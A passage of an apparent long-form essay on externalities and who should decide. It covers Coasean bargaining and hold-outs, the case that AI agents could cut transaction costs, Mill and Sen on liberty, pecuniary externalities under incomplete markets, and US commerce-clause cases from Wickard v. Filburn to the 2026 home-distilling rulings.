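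If every figure in that range is equally likely, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when Bridgman values the noise at least £25 more than Sturges values quiet. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the ones with the least to gain, so the two men lose only about 16% of the possible benefit. For two neighbours, that may well be better than paying for a lawsuit.

Large groups do much worse. Suppose 100 households have a right to quiet, and an owner wants to open a workshop beside them that he values at 8,000. The noise would cost each household between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely, so the total harm is about 5,000 and the workshop should open. But one household's claim will rarely decide the outcome, so each can exaggerate its harm at little risk. The owner would have to pay nearly every household as if it were the worst affected, which would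 cost almost 10,000. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that in cases like this, as the group and the stakes grow together, the chance of agreement falls towards zero under any procedure that lets everyone refuse and brings in no outside money.

### What AI agents would change

Transaction costs are the obstacle that AI seems most likely to reduce. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them, and imagines agents that negotiate for people and verify what others have agreed to. Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes such a world in the most detail. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

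In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma. Their AI agent quotes a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices immediately. No council has to choose between banning trucks and letting them all through. The state would still run the courts and protect basic rights. It would also forbid actions that risk catastrophe, such as making a dangerous pathogen, because Krier doesn't think people should be able to buy permission for them.

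Krier also has an answer to hold-outs. Households near a proposed building would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn their answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for all. He thinks households would then do best to answer honestly. But even if they did, the workshop wouldn't open. Among 100 households, the highest minimum will probably be about 99. A payment that all of them accept therefore comes to about 9,900 in total, and the owner can pay at most 8,000. At 70 each, the workshop could open and its owner would still gain 1,000, but about 30 households would have to accept less than their minimum and would be worse off.

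Some of Krier's other remedies do make people give way. A household that named a very high price would pay a regular tax on that figure, and a group that blocked a project would have to compensate everyone who lost by it. These rules might work well, but they would work by weakening the right to refuse, and someone would need the authority to impose them.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter on AI agents in digital markets. They expect agents to make it much cheaper to search, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance. But agents may also flood markets with offers, much as AI-written applications already overwhelm employers, and may hide information to get a better price. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall. They also point out that an agent can keep negotiating for months without using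 up anyone's time. That should help it find good deals, but people settle partly because they get tired, so hold-outs could become more stubborn.

One reader who replied to Krier on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, feared that people with stronger agents would cheat the payment system and get away with it, so that bargaining would favour the rich. Another pointed out that some friction is useful, since going to trouble over something is evidence of caring about it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also partly serve its developer, a platform or an advertiser. If the workshop's owner also supplied the households' agents, their low prices wouldn't prove much.

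Imas and Krishnan ran a small experiment on how AI agents trade. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. Pairs could barter successfully, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. A central planner with full information did only slightly better, and letting the agents write IOUs helped little. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, every transaction succeeded.

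This is poor evidence against central planning, because an ordinary computer program that knew what everyone had and wanted could have solved the puzzle. Stronger models might also barter better. The more useful finding is that the agents could explain why money would help but didn't invent it. They did well once someone designed a market for them, and the designer didn't have to choose any of the trades.

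### Cheap bargaining against cheap central knowledge

Krier thinks that agents weaken the case for a central planner. Much of what matters in a dispute is local and unspoken, such as how much quiet a baby needs for a nap, and officials in a capital can't know it. But if an agent had enough information about its owner to put a price on the nap, it could send that price to a planner as easily as to the neighbours, and the planner would have the information that Coase couldn't imagine anyone collecting. One of Krier's readers similarly argued that central control might work with an AI in charge, since the AI could have specialized local parts and local feedback.

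A loyal agent might misreport the price, as the first district did when it denied caring about parks. It would exaggerate to the neighbours to get more money and to the planner to get a better policy. An AI that could infer people's real wants from their behaviour would help both arrangements. A centre that knew what the noise was worth to each man could impose the best outcome on Wigmore Street, but it could also suggest a fair price and leave the two men to accept it. So better knowledge at the centre isn't in itself a reason to move the decision there.

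The planner's advantage is that it can compel people to take part. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet devised payments that give people a reason to report their wants honestly, lead to the best decision and need no outside money. The scheme requires that the organizer know roughly how people's wants vary and that nobody can opt out, even someone who expects to lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result assumes that people can opt out.

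But compulsion doesn't require a global body. A neighbourhood association could bind the 100 households to a majority vote on the workshop, and a regional government could run the matching grant for the park. Easy bargaining therefore favours local decision when few people have a serious stake, or when those who do already belong to a body that can bind them. The case for a larger planner is stronger when the people with a stake are many, scattered and free to refuse.

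When an effect is spread thinly over nearly everyone, whoever starts with the right will usually keep it. If everyone affected by the village's Sunday closing had a right to stop it, the village would have to buy billions of consents and would never get them all. If the village has the right, outsiders would have to raise enough money to change its mind. Each could avoid contributing by claiming not to care, so they would probably fail too, unless their combined gain were far larger than the village's loss. Faster agents wouldn't change this, because Mailath and Postlewaite's result holds even when negotiating is free. Somebody has to decide beforehand which effects give outsiders a right, and Krier leaves this to existing law and democratic politics. In the village's case, that decision would almost entirely determine whether the shops open on Sunday.

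## A neighbour's book and a rival's prices: which effects count

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered which effects give outsiders a right to interfere. He argued that society has no business interfering with conduct that concerns only the person who engages in it. He also raised the objection that such conduct is hard to find, because nobody is "an entirely isolated being". A man who ruins his health or wastes his money hurts the people who depend on him, leaves the community a little poorer and may lead others to copy him.

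Mill accepted that the harm people do to themselves can seriously affect those close to them and, to a smaller degree, society at large, but he denied that every such effect gives society authority to act. Society may act when someone breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to other people, or when there is definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or the public. If a man's drinking leaves him unable to pay his debts, society may punish him for not paying them, but not for the drinking. He would be just as guilty if he had put his creditors' money into a prudent investment. Society shouldn't punish anyone simply for being drunk, but it should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty. Mill called the remaining effects "constructive" injury, such as the loss of the useful work that a sober man might have done. He thought society could put up with these for the sake of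 freedom.

Mill also described what happens without such a limit. The secretary of a temperance association campaigning to ban the sale of alcohol claimed a right to legislate whenever other people's social acts invaded his "social rights". He said the drink trade caused disorder, created misery that he paid taxes to relieve, and weakened a society whose help he was entitled to. These effects may all have been real, but Mill thought that anyone who reasoned this way was claiming a right to have everyone else behave perfectly, and that such a right would justify any violation of liberty.

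Mill's chapter also covers Sunday closing. He wrote that if everyone worked on Sundays, people would end up doing seven days' work for six days' pay, so a law might rightly suspend most large-scale work for one day a week. He didn't think this justified closing museums or stopping trains, because the recreation of many was worth the labour of a few who had freely chosen the job. On this view, the case for the village's closing law depends on whether shop staff would otherwise have little choice about working on Sundays. The foreign cannery has no claim, since the village has no obligation to buy its tins.

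Mill's test excludes most of the links in the chain from the village's vote to the rest of the world. But the test relies on certain interests that "ought to be considered as rights", and the temperance campaigner thought he had a right to a sober society. To answer the campaigner, we need a reason to count one kind of effect and ignore another.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Disapproval is the most tempting effect to ignore, because if it counts, anyone who dislikes what the village does on Sundays has a stake in the decision, however far away they live.

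*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that taking such preferences seriously can conflict with even a tiny amount of personal freedom. Sen wrote that it should be up to you whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community is "nosey enough" to care. His best-known example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like no one to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have no one read it. In a version quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd wants to corrupt Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book, and Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's.

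Suppose that each man controls his own reading, and that society also respects any preference the two men share.

| Choice | Who settles it | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it, or no one does | Prude, because only his own reading is at stake | No one reads it |
| Lewd reads it, or no one does | Lewd, for the same reason | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it, or Lewd does | Both men, who agree | Prude reads it |

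So Lewd reading the book is better than no one reading it, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, and no one reading it is better than Prude reading it. Whichever outcome society picks, its rules rank another higher. Sen proved more generally that if a rule has to work for any preferences people might have, it can't both respect unanimous preferences and give two people the final say over even one choice each.

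If each man makes his own choice, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. A central body that always acted on unanimous preferences would have to reject the outcome of the men's own choices, and either of the other outcomes overrides one man's choice about his own reading.

They could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd agrees not to. But Prude would still prefer to put it down. Sen later pointed out that enforcing the deal would mean checking that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages. A machine that watched every reader could check this easily, but most people would find such surveillance worse than the original problem.

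### Leaving out preferences about other people's lives

The cycle disappears if society counts only what each man wants for himself. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd reads it. But society then ignores a change that both men would welcome.

Mill ignored such preferences because he saw "no parity" between someone's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at his holding it. He compared them to an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. The comparison assumes that we already know who owns the purse, but the temperance campaigner would say that other people's drinking is partly his to decide.

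The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason that doesn't depend on prior ownership. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what people get for themselves, from *external preferences*, about what others should get. Suppose many healthy people want scarce medicine to go to white patients, even when black patients need it more. If a government counts that preference, a black patient's chance of treatment depends partly on how little other people think of him. Friendly preferences cause a similar problem. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' wishes in effect count twice. Dworkin thought counting external preferences failed to treat people as equals.

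The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view from utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. He first excluded only hostile preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone and so can't require us to help one person hurt another. He later excluded kindly preferences about others too, because people with many friends would otherwise count for more than people with few. A child's own interest in being healthy would still count, but the mother's wish for it would not.

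These motives are hard to tell apart in a vote. A villager may vote to close the shops to have a quiet street, to get the neighbours into church, or both. Dworkin thought that governments couldn't reliably separate such motives, and that people therefore need rights to protect certain choices from majorities. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* raises a related problem with escaping Sen's paradox by assuming that people aren't nosy. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view, people are free only if others couldn't interfere with them even if they wanted to, so it isn't enough that the neighbours happen not to be nosy. A rule that disregards any nosy preferences people might have protects freedom better.

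A more serious worry is that powerful people can dismiss real harm as mere offence. For a long time it was easy to treat non-smokers' complaints about other people's smoke as fussiness, though the smoke was presumably already giving some of them lung cancer. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women died of lung cancer more often if their husbands smoked heavily.

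One of Mill's own examples has the same weakness. Many people in Britain wanted to suppress polygamy among the Mormons in Utah. Mill disliked polygamy, but he didn't think it could be banned merely because it was a scandal to people "some thousands of miles distant". He added that the wives had entered these marriages voluntarily, although he also said that custom taught women to think marriage "the one thing needful". If a wife had no real choice, the case for helping her would rest on the harm to her, and would be just as good if no one in Britain had been shocked. So we can disregard the outsiders' disgust and still ask whether the practice harms anyone, but neither the husband nor the shocked outsider is an ideal judge of that.

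### Customers lost to a cheaper rival

Most of the village's effects on distant people come through prices and sales rather than disapproval. *The Problem of Externalities*, a chapter in a public finance textbook, says that an economy is so interdependent that almost any important activity affects third parties. The usual loose definition of an externality is therefore too broad to guide policy, and economists have traditionally narrowed it by excluding *pecuniary externalities*, which are effects on others that work only through market prices.

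Suppose a baker sells 200 loaves a week at £3 each. A rival with a better oven opens nearby, and the price falls to £2.90. The baker loses £20 a week on those 200 loaves, and the customers gain £20. Customers may also buy a few more loaves, but someone who buys an extra loaf only because it is 10p cheaper gains at most 10p from it. Almost the whole effect of a small price change is therefore money moving from one person to another. By contrast, the downstream town lost more from the sewage than the upstream town saved by dumping it in the river.

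The gains and losses cancel in this way if the market is competitive and complete. *Competitive* means no buyer or seller is big enough to set the price. *Complete* means people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against any misfortune. If people also know what they are buying and there are no ordinary externalities, the result is Pareto-efficient, so even a perfectly informed planner couldn't help some people without hurting others.

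This is little comfort to the baker if he goes bankrupt. The total is unchanged, but he may be much poorer than his customers, and his country may owe him unemployment pay or retraining. It can provide these without deciding who may open a bakery. If people had a say in every decision that lost them customers, every new shop would need its competitors' permission. Mill thought people who lose in fair competition have no right to be spared the loss, and most market economies work on that basis.

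### When price changes stop cancelling out

Real markets aren't complete. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, point out that people can't insure their earning ability and businesses can't insure their profits. They constructed a small example to show why this matters. (Lee later became prime minister of Singapore.)

The example can be retold as a story about weather. Half the population grows apples and half grows barley, and everyone wants both. Wet and dry years are equally likely. An apple grower who prepares entirely for a wet year gets 2 units if it is wet and nothing if it is dry. One who prepares entirely for a dry year gets 1 unit if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Growers can also divide their effort between the two. Barley growers face the same choice with wet and dry reversed.

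With no insurance, growers protect themselves by putting a lot of effort into the kind of year that suits them worst. Apple growers put about 56% of their effort into wet years. If they all raised that share to 60%, and barley growers did the same for dry years, everyone would be better off. Apples would be cheaper in wet years, when barley growers are poor, and barley would be cheaper in dry years, when apple growers are poor. These price changes would partly replace the missing insurance. But no single grower can move the price, so none has a reason to go first.

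In this example, then, effects that work only through prices leave everyone worse off than they need to be, but the loss is small. Telling everyone what to grow would raise expected well-being from 1.2091 to 1.2106, which is about as good as having a quarter of one per cent more of both goods. If there were a market that let the growers insure one another, they would put two-thirds of their effort into their good years, and the gain would be about 2.6%, roughly ten times as large.

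A planner would also have to know whether to encourage more caution or less. Lee and Zeckhauser give a second example, in which everyone would gain from being more cautious. If everyone faces the same opportunities and luck, inefficiencies of this kind don't arise.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1986) showed in *Existence, regularity, and constrained suboptimality of competitive allocations* that such examples are typical. They studied economies in which people can trade some financial assets but can't cover every risk. Their planner can't create new kinds of insurance and can only change who holds the existing assets before people go on trading as usual. Even so, the planner can typically make everyone better off. People spend extra money on different things, so moving assets around changes relative prices, which can shift purchasing power towards people when they need it most.

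*Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete* (Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues, 1990) extended the result to companies' investment decisions. The earlier finding that stock markets direct investment efficiently applied to an economy with only one good, which has no relative prices to change. With two or more goods, a government could almost always make everyone better off by redirecting investment and arranging some payments between people.

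Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, found that imperfect information has similar effects. If buyers of used cars can judge only the average quality on sale, each seller's decision to sell changes that average for everyone else. A small tax that raises the average can then make everyone better off, provided the government compensates anyone who would lose. Greenwald and Stiglitz thought that economies with incomplete markets and imperfect information were, "for practical purposes, all economies".

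They also answered the objection that one person's effect on prices is too small to matter. In an economy of a million people, one person's choice may move a price only a thousandth as much as in an economy of a thousand. But a thousand times as many people pay that price, so the total effect doesn't shrink as the economy grows. The gains and losses would cancel if markets were complete, but in actual markets they generally don't.

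This is the most rigorous version of the claim that everything spills over, so nobody can dismiss the cannery's losses just because they came through the market. Since price effects cross borders, a strict reading of the externality criterion would give the decision to a global body. But the theorems show only that some improvement almost always exists, not that it is large or that anyone could find it. Greenwald and Stiglitz admit that they could not give such simple policy advice for an economy that had several of these faults at once, as real economies do, and they leave out the politics of getting the right tax adopted.

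Like the charge for dumping sewage, the usual remedies leave most decisions with the people who already make them. In one example, partly insured drivers don't bear the full cost of accidents, so a tax on alcohol does some good. The government should raise the tax until a further increase would take away more enjoyment than the reduction in accidents is worth.

### Effects that leave nothing to improve

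Even a real effect that doesn't come from disapproval or prices may give no reason to change anything. In *Externality* (1962), Buchanan and Stubblebine called an externality *Pareto-relevant* only if the activity can be changed in a way that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Otherwise, the externality is irrelevant to policy, however much those affected dislike it.

Suppose that each year quiet Sundays are worth £50,000 to the village and the extra traffic does £8,000 of harm in the next town. The town couldn't pay the village enough to open the shops, and an order to open them would destroy £42,000 of value. The village's decision should stand even though it makes people outside the village worse off.

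The answer can be different for a smaller change. If the village could spend £3,000 on signs that sent drivers away from the houses and spared the town £5,000 of the harm, the traffic would be Pareto-relevant, because the town could pay the village any amount between £3,000 and £5,000 and both would be better off. So we have to ask whether some particular change would help outsiders more than it cost the village, not only whether the closing law hurts them.

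Benefits work the same way. On her website Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling imagines a gardener whose flowers delight everyone who walks past. A neighbour offers the gardener $20. If she has already planted so much that $20 wouldn't persuade her to plant more, the payment just moves money between them. The neighbours do benefit from the garden, but that isn't a reason to subsidize it unless their combined benefits would justify another flower bed.

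Buchanan and Stubblebine argue that seeing an externality does not establish "a prima facie case for intervention". Even after people have made every worthwhile change, some will still affect others. A well-run factory may still produce a little smoke because removing the last of it would cost more than the damage it causes.

This helps explain why not everyone affected by a decision needs to take part in it. Haddock (2007) argues in *Irrelevant Externality Angst* that many people may feel real effects that don't change which option is best, and that the few whose gains or losses would change it can then settle the matter well for everyone. If the village and the people on the busy road agree on the signs, drivers from farther away may benefit without joining the talks.

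Pareto relevance can't replace the exclusion of disapproval, though, because it counts people's wishes regardless of the reasons behind them. If Prude would pay £50 to stop Lewd reading the book, and Lewd would give it up for £20, Lewd's reading is a Pareto-relevant externality. Someone who thinks Prude should have no say in what Lewd reads needs Dworkin's argument or Mill's as well.

Whether an effect is relevant also depends on the cost of doing something about it. In *The Problem of Externality*, Dahlman (1979) considered a steel mill whose smoke dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. If reaching an agreement would cost more than it would gain, he argued, the smoke is Pareto-irrelevant and the amount of pollution is already optimal. He applied the same reasoning to smog in Los Angeles. Calling the smog a market failure assumes that a government could do better, which he thought theory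 alone could never prove.

Suppose the smoke costs the laundry £50, the mill could prevent it for £30, and reaching an agreement would cost £25. The laundry should put up with the smoke, since stopping it would cost £55. If AI cut the cost of agreeing to £5, stopping the smoke would cost only £35 and be well worth it. Very capable AI would probably make many effects that we now rightly ignore worth acting on, though the mill and the laundry could still settle this one themselves.

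## A farmer's own wheat: adding up small effects in American law

One mill's smoke may do too little harm to be worth stopping, but the smoke of a hundred mills can blacken a city. Anyone who wants to ignore small effects therefore has to say whether they mean the effect of one act or the total effect of all similar acts. American judges have argued about this since the 1940s, because the answer largely determines what the national government may regulate.

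The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. Congress may regulate commerce "among the several States", and it may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers. So it can set rules for wheat on its way from Kansas to New York. But much of what happens inside one state also affects trade between states, and the courts had to say when a local act affects that trade enough for Congress to step in. (People also use the commerce clause to attack state laws for their effects elsewhere, such as California's rule on pork, but that is a separate dispute.)

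For decades the Supreme Court classified farming, mining and manufacturing as local activities whose effects on trade between states were only "indirect". In 1895 it refused to let the government break up a company that refined nearly all the country's sugar, because refining was manufacturing, not commerce. This distinction became less convincing as more businesses sold to the whole country, and by 1942 the Court had abandoned it.

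### 239 bushels

Roscoe Filburn kept cows and chickens on a small farm in Ohio and grew a little winter wheat. He usually sold some of the wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and saved the rest for seed. Under a 1938 law, the federal government tried to keep the price of wheat up by limiting how much each farm could grow. It allotted Filburn 11.1 acres for his 1941 crop. He sowed 23 and harvested 239 bushels from the extra 11.9 acres. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel, so he owed $117.11. He could have avoided it by storing the extra wheat or giving it to the government, but he did neither and sued.

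Filburn argued that growing and using wheat on his own farm was a local activity beyond Congress's reach. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), Justice Robert Jackson rejected this argument for a unanimous Supreme Court. He observed that judges had sometimes used the word "direct" to state a conclusion rather than to reach one. Congress could regulate even a local activity, he wrote, if it "exerts a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce".

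Filburn's 239 bushels can't have had such an effect on their own. American farmers harvested more than 900 million bushels that year, so his extra wheat was about one part in four million. Jackson granted that Filburn's own effect might be trivial, but he judged it together with the effect of everyone in the same position. Farmers who grow their own wheat don't need to buy any, and if the price rises they may sell what they had meant to keep. The amount of wheat farmers used at home varied from year to year by more than a fifth of an average crop, easily enough to move the national price. Congress could therefore regulate all such farmers, including Filburn.

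In its introduction to the case, the historical documents website Teaching American History calls this the most far-reaching use of the commerce power the Court has ever approved.

### Why adding up removes the threshold

Suppose Congress may act only when an effect on trade is larger than some threshold. If the effects of similar acts are added together, the total will pass the threshold when enough people do the same thing, however small each effect is, and the United States has hundreds of millions of people. A threshold for the total therefore excludes only acts that are both rare and small in their effect.

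Whoever defines the group also chooses N, the number of people whose effects are added up. Filburn could be counted among farmers who exceeded their quotas, farmers who used their own wheat, or people who make at home what they could have bought. The last group includes everyone who cooks dinner. If an American household eats at home one more evening a week instead of spending $40 at a restaurant, restaurants lose $2,080 a year. If all of the country's roughly 130 million households did the same, restaurants would lose about $270 billion a year. Jackson needed to count only farmers who used their own wheat, but his reasoning contains no rule for how broadly to define the group.

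It is often right to add up small effects. If a thousand households each tip a bucket of waste into the river, judging each bucket on its own will leave the river filthy. But a rule that stops everyone also burdens everyone, so those burdens must be added up too. Suppose each of N acts does harm e to outsiders, giving up the act burdens the person by c, and running the rule costs a fixed amount F. The rule does more good than harm only if N × (e − c) is larger than F. When c is larger than e, a larger N makes the rule worse. A large N can justify the expense of running a rule, but it can't justify a rule that burdens each person more than it spares outsiders, unless the harm grows faster than the number of acts, as it does in a river that can absorb ten buckets but not a thousand.

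The Court in *Wickard* asked only whether N × e was large. It left the rest of the sum to Congress, and it is doubtful that the wheat quotas would have passed that fuller test. Filburn's extra wheat affected other people almost entirely by lowering the price, so buyers gained what growers lost. In 1941 farmers who kept to the scheme received about $1.16 a bushel, while the world price was 40 cents. Bread buyers helped pay the difference. The government had to put the quotas to a vote among the farmers they would bind, and 81% of those voting approved. Bread buyers had no say in the quotas except through electing Congress.

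Federal policy had also created much of the spillover. Price support kept wheat at nearly three times the world price, which made it worth planting on land that farmers might otherwise have used for something else, and each extra bushel made that price harder to maintain. Without the support, Filburn's 11.9 acres would not have threatened a national programme. A central decision can turn an act that concerned nobody else into one that undermines the policy, which gives the central authority a reason to make further decisions.

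### Guns, violence and the length of the chain

For more than fifty years after *Wickard*, the Court never found private conduct too remote from commerce for Congress to regulate. In 1992, a student named Alfonso Lopez took a handgun to his high school in San Antonio, and prosecutors charged him under a federal law against guns near schools. The government's lawyers argued that violent crime raises the cost of insurance across the country and makes people reluctant to travel to dangerous places. They added that frightened students learn less and so become less productive workers.

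In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist did not deny that each link might be real. He objected that he could see no limit to the reasoning, which would let Congress regulate anything that affects people's productivity, including marriage, divorce and child custody. Carrying a gun to school was also not an economic activity, and the ban was not part of a larger scheme for regulating one.

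Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the main dissent. He thought the Court should consider the combined effect of all the guns in and around schools, as Jackson had considered all the farmers. He thought it should then ask only whether Congress could reasonably have found that effect significant, because Congress is better than a court at gathering evidence and the Constitution gave it the job of regulating commerce. Breyer had a good case on that test. Surveys had found that about 4% of high-school students carried a gun to school at least occasionally, and that 12% of those in cities had had shots fired at them. He listed dozens of studies linking violence to poor schooling, and poor schooling to lower earnings and to firms' decisions about where to set up.

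Breyer also thought the majority was reviving the old practice of sorting activities by name. In 1964 the Court had let Congress forbid racial discrimination at a family barbecue restaurant in Alabama, because discrimination by all such restaurants reduced trade between states. He saw no reason for the damage guns did to education to count for less. He denied that his view would give Congress control of family life or of everything schools do. He argued that guns in classrooms were an unusually acute threat, and that researchers had documented the link between education and the economy better than most such links.

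Rehnquist replied that Breyer hadn't named any activity that the states could regulate and Congress couldn't. The reply was fair, because Breyer's limit depends on some links being harder to prove than others, and better research would weaken it.

Congress did plenty of research before it passed a law in 1994 that let victims of violence motivated by gender sue their attackers in federal court. It held years of hearings, and a Senate report put the cost of domestic violence at $5 billion to $10 billion a year. Christy Brzonkala sued under the law, saying that two football players at her Virginia university had raped her. Thirty-six states supported the law before the Supreme Court, and one opposed it. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the same five justices struck it down. They held that Congress may not regulate violence that isn't economic just because all of it together affects trade,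 reasoning that Congress could otherwise take over the punishment of every murder.

So the size of an effect was no longer enough. The Court said the chains of inference were too long, but the number of steps doesn't distinguish these cases from Filburn's. He grows wheat, so he buys less, the price falls, and a farmer in Kansas earns less. The chain from a gun in a classroom to the national economy has about as many steps, and a lawyer can lengthen or shorten either chain by describing it in more or less detail. The steps in the wheat case are more reliable, but the justices in *Lopez* and *Morrison* did not base their decisions on a finding that the evidence was weak.

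The second ruling had a more lasting practical effect than the first. In 1996 Congress passed the school gun ban again, but limited it to guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it. Nearly every gun in America meets that requirement because it has crossed a state line, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. Congress never restored the right to sue that the Court struck down in *Morrison*.

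### Six marijuana plants

The main test of the Court's other limit, that only the effects of economic activity may be added up, was *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants at home in California to treat her back pain, as state law allowed. Federal agents destroyed them in 2002. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued and lost by six votes to three.

Justice John Paul Stevens used a dictionary definition of economics as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities. Monson was growing and using marijuana, a commodity, so her activity was economic, unlike carrying a gun. Stevens added that Congress could reasonably fear that some home-grown marijuana would reach the illegal market and make the national ban harder to enforce.

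Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in dissent that this definition covers most of what people do at home. She also noted that the wheat law had exempted plantings of less than 200 bushels, about six tons, so the Court in *Wickard* had never approved control over someone growing a little for the kitchen. She argued that the majority was also rewarding Congress for regulating broadly, since Congress could reach a local act by making it part of a larger scheme. Justice Clarence Thomas warned that if Congress could regulate these plants, "then it can regulate anything", a line that the libertarian magazine Reason quoted this July.

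Thomas was exaggerating a little, because violent crime and other conduct that produces or trades nothing remained outside Congress's reach. The economic-activity test has lasted, but it excludes little of ordinary life, and what it excludes depends hardly at all on how much outsiders suffer. Congress may add up the effects of growing six plants in a garden but not those of violence costing billions of dollars. This makes no sense as a measure of which acts affect outsiders enough to justify federal regulation. It makes more sense as a division of subjects, giving markets to Congress and ordinary crime to the states, though the dictionary definition allows Congress's share to grow very large.

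### People who buy nothing

In 2010 Congress required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment to the government. Many uninsured people eventually need treatment that they can't pay for, and hospitals pass on the cost. Congress put the unpaid bills at $43 billion for 2008 and found that they added more than $1,000 a year to the average family's premiums. This extended Jackson's reasoning about adding up small effects from a farmer who grew wheat to people who had not bought insurance.

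In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices refused to extend the commerce power this far. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress could regulate only commerce that already existed, so it couldn't make people buy something on the ground that their not buying it affected others. He pointed out that people with bad diets also raise everyone's medical costs, and that on the government's theory Congress could order them to buy vegetables.

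Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that almost everyone uses medical care sooner or later, so the uninsured were already in the market and choosing to let others cover the risk. She also cited Jackson's acknowledgment that the quotas would force some farmers to buy wheat they could have grown.

The same conduct can often be described as either an act or an omission. The upstream town in the river example dumps its sewage, which is an act, or fails to build a treatment plant, which is an omission. Yet Roberts's distinction does protect people's freedom to choose. A law that forbids one choice leaves people all the others, whereas an order to buy insurance removes every choice except buying it. And at any moment a person is doing one thing and leaving countless others undone, so a central body that could add up omissions would have far more to correct.

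The distinction still stands, but it made little difference to the insurance rule. Roberts joined four other justices in upholding the payment as a tax, so Congress could charge people for going without insurance even though it couldn't order them to buy it. Congress later cut the payment to zero, starting in 2019.

### Whiskey at home

The latest cases resemble Filburn's so closely that one might expect the Court to reconsider *Wickard*. A federal law of 1868 forbids distilling spirits in a home or in a connected shed or yard. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. John Ream, who owns a brewpub in Ohio, wants to make whiskey for himself and his wife. Members of the Hobby Distillers Association in Texas have similar plans, including one for apple-pie-flavoured vodka.

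A federal trial judge in Texas ruled for the hobbyists in 2024. For brevity, he assumed that all home distilling in the country, taken together, would substantially affect commerce. He still found that the ban exceeded the commerce power, because federal law regulates permits, bottling and labels for alcohol but doesn't control how much anyone may produce. Federal law had controlled production of wheat and marijuana. On that reasoning, Congress could gain power over Ream's kitchen by first taking control of production at every distillery in the country. That gives Congress much the same incentive to regulate broadly that O'Connor had complained about.

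The government did not contest this part of the ruling on appeal. It relied on Congress's power to tax spirits, arguing that a still in a cellar is hard to inspect. On 10 April 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the government. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the ban reduces revenue by stopping people from making taxable spirits. If Congress could forbid something at home because it might conceal taxable activity, she thought, it could make remote work a crime. Both Texas rulings are in the appendix to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the government's request that the Supreme Court hear the case.

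Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in Ream's case. Judge Raymond Kethledge relied on the long history of people evading the tax on spirits. In 1867 a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of the country's spirits escaped the tax. Kethledge said his reasoning would not let Congress tax bread and then ban home baking, because nobody had shown a comparable history of evasion by bakers.

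Jones raised the same objection as Rehnquist in *Lopez*, but about a different power, and Kethledge answered it much as Breyer had, by pointing to the facts of one case. The evidence for those facts is open to dispute. Sauer and colleagues cite a witness who told the committee about a still in the cellar of a house. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Ream's lawyers, Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, point out that the committee's 280-page report is mostly about large commercial distillers who bribed tax officers. The tax was $2 a gallon, more than the spirits themselves sold for. Two inspectors, asked whether they had found illegal stills hidden in homes, said they never had. The report is good evidence that evasion was rampant, but much weaker evidence that home distillers were responsible.

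The government has a better reply to the claim that the ban reduces revenue, which is that any condition on a taxed activity, even a duty to register, will make some people give up the activity. Sauer and colleagues argue that the question should be whether the tax is easier to collect from those who comply, and that Congress is entitled to judge whether this outweighs the lost revenue.

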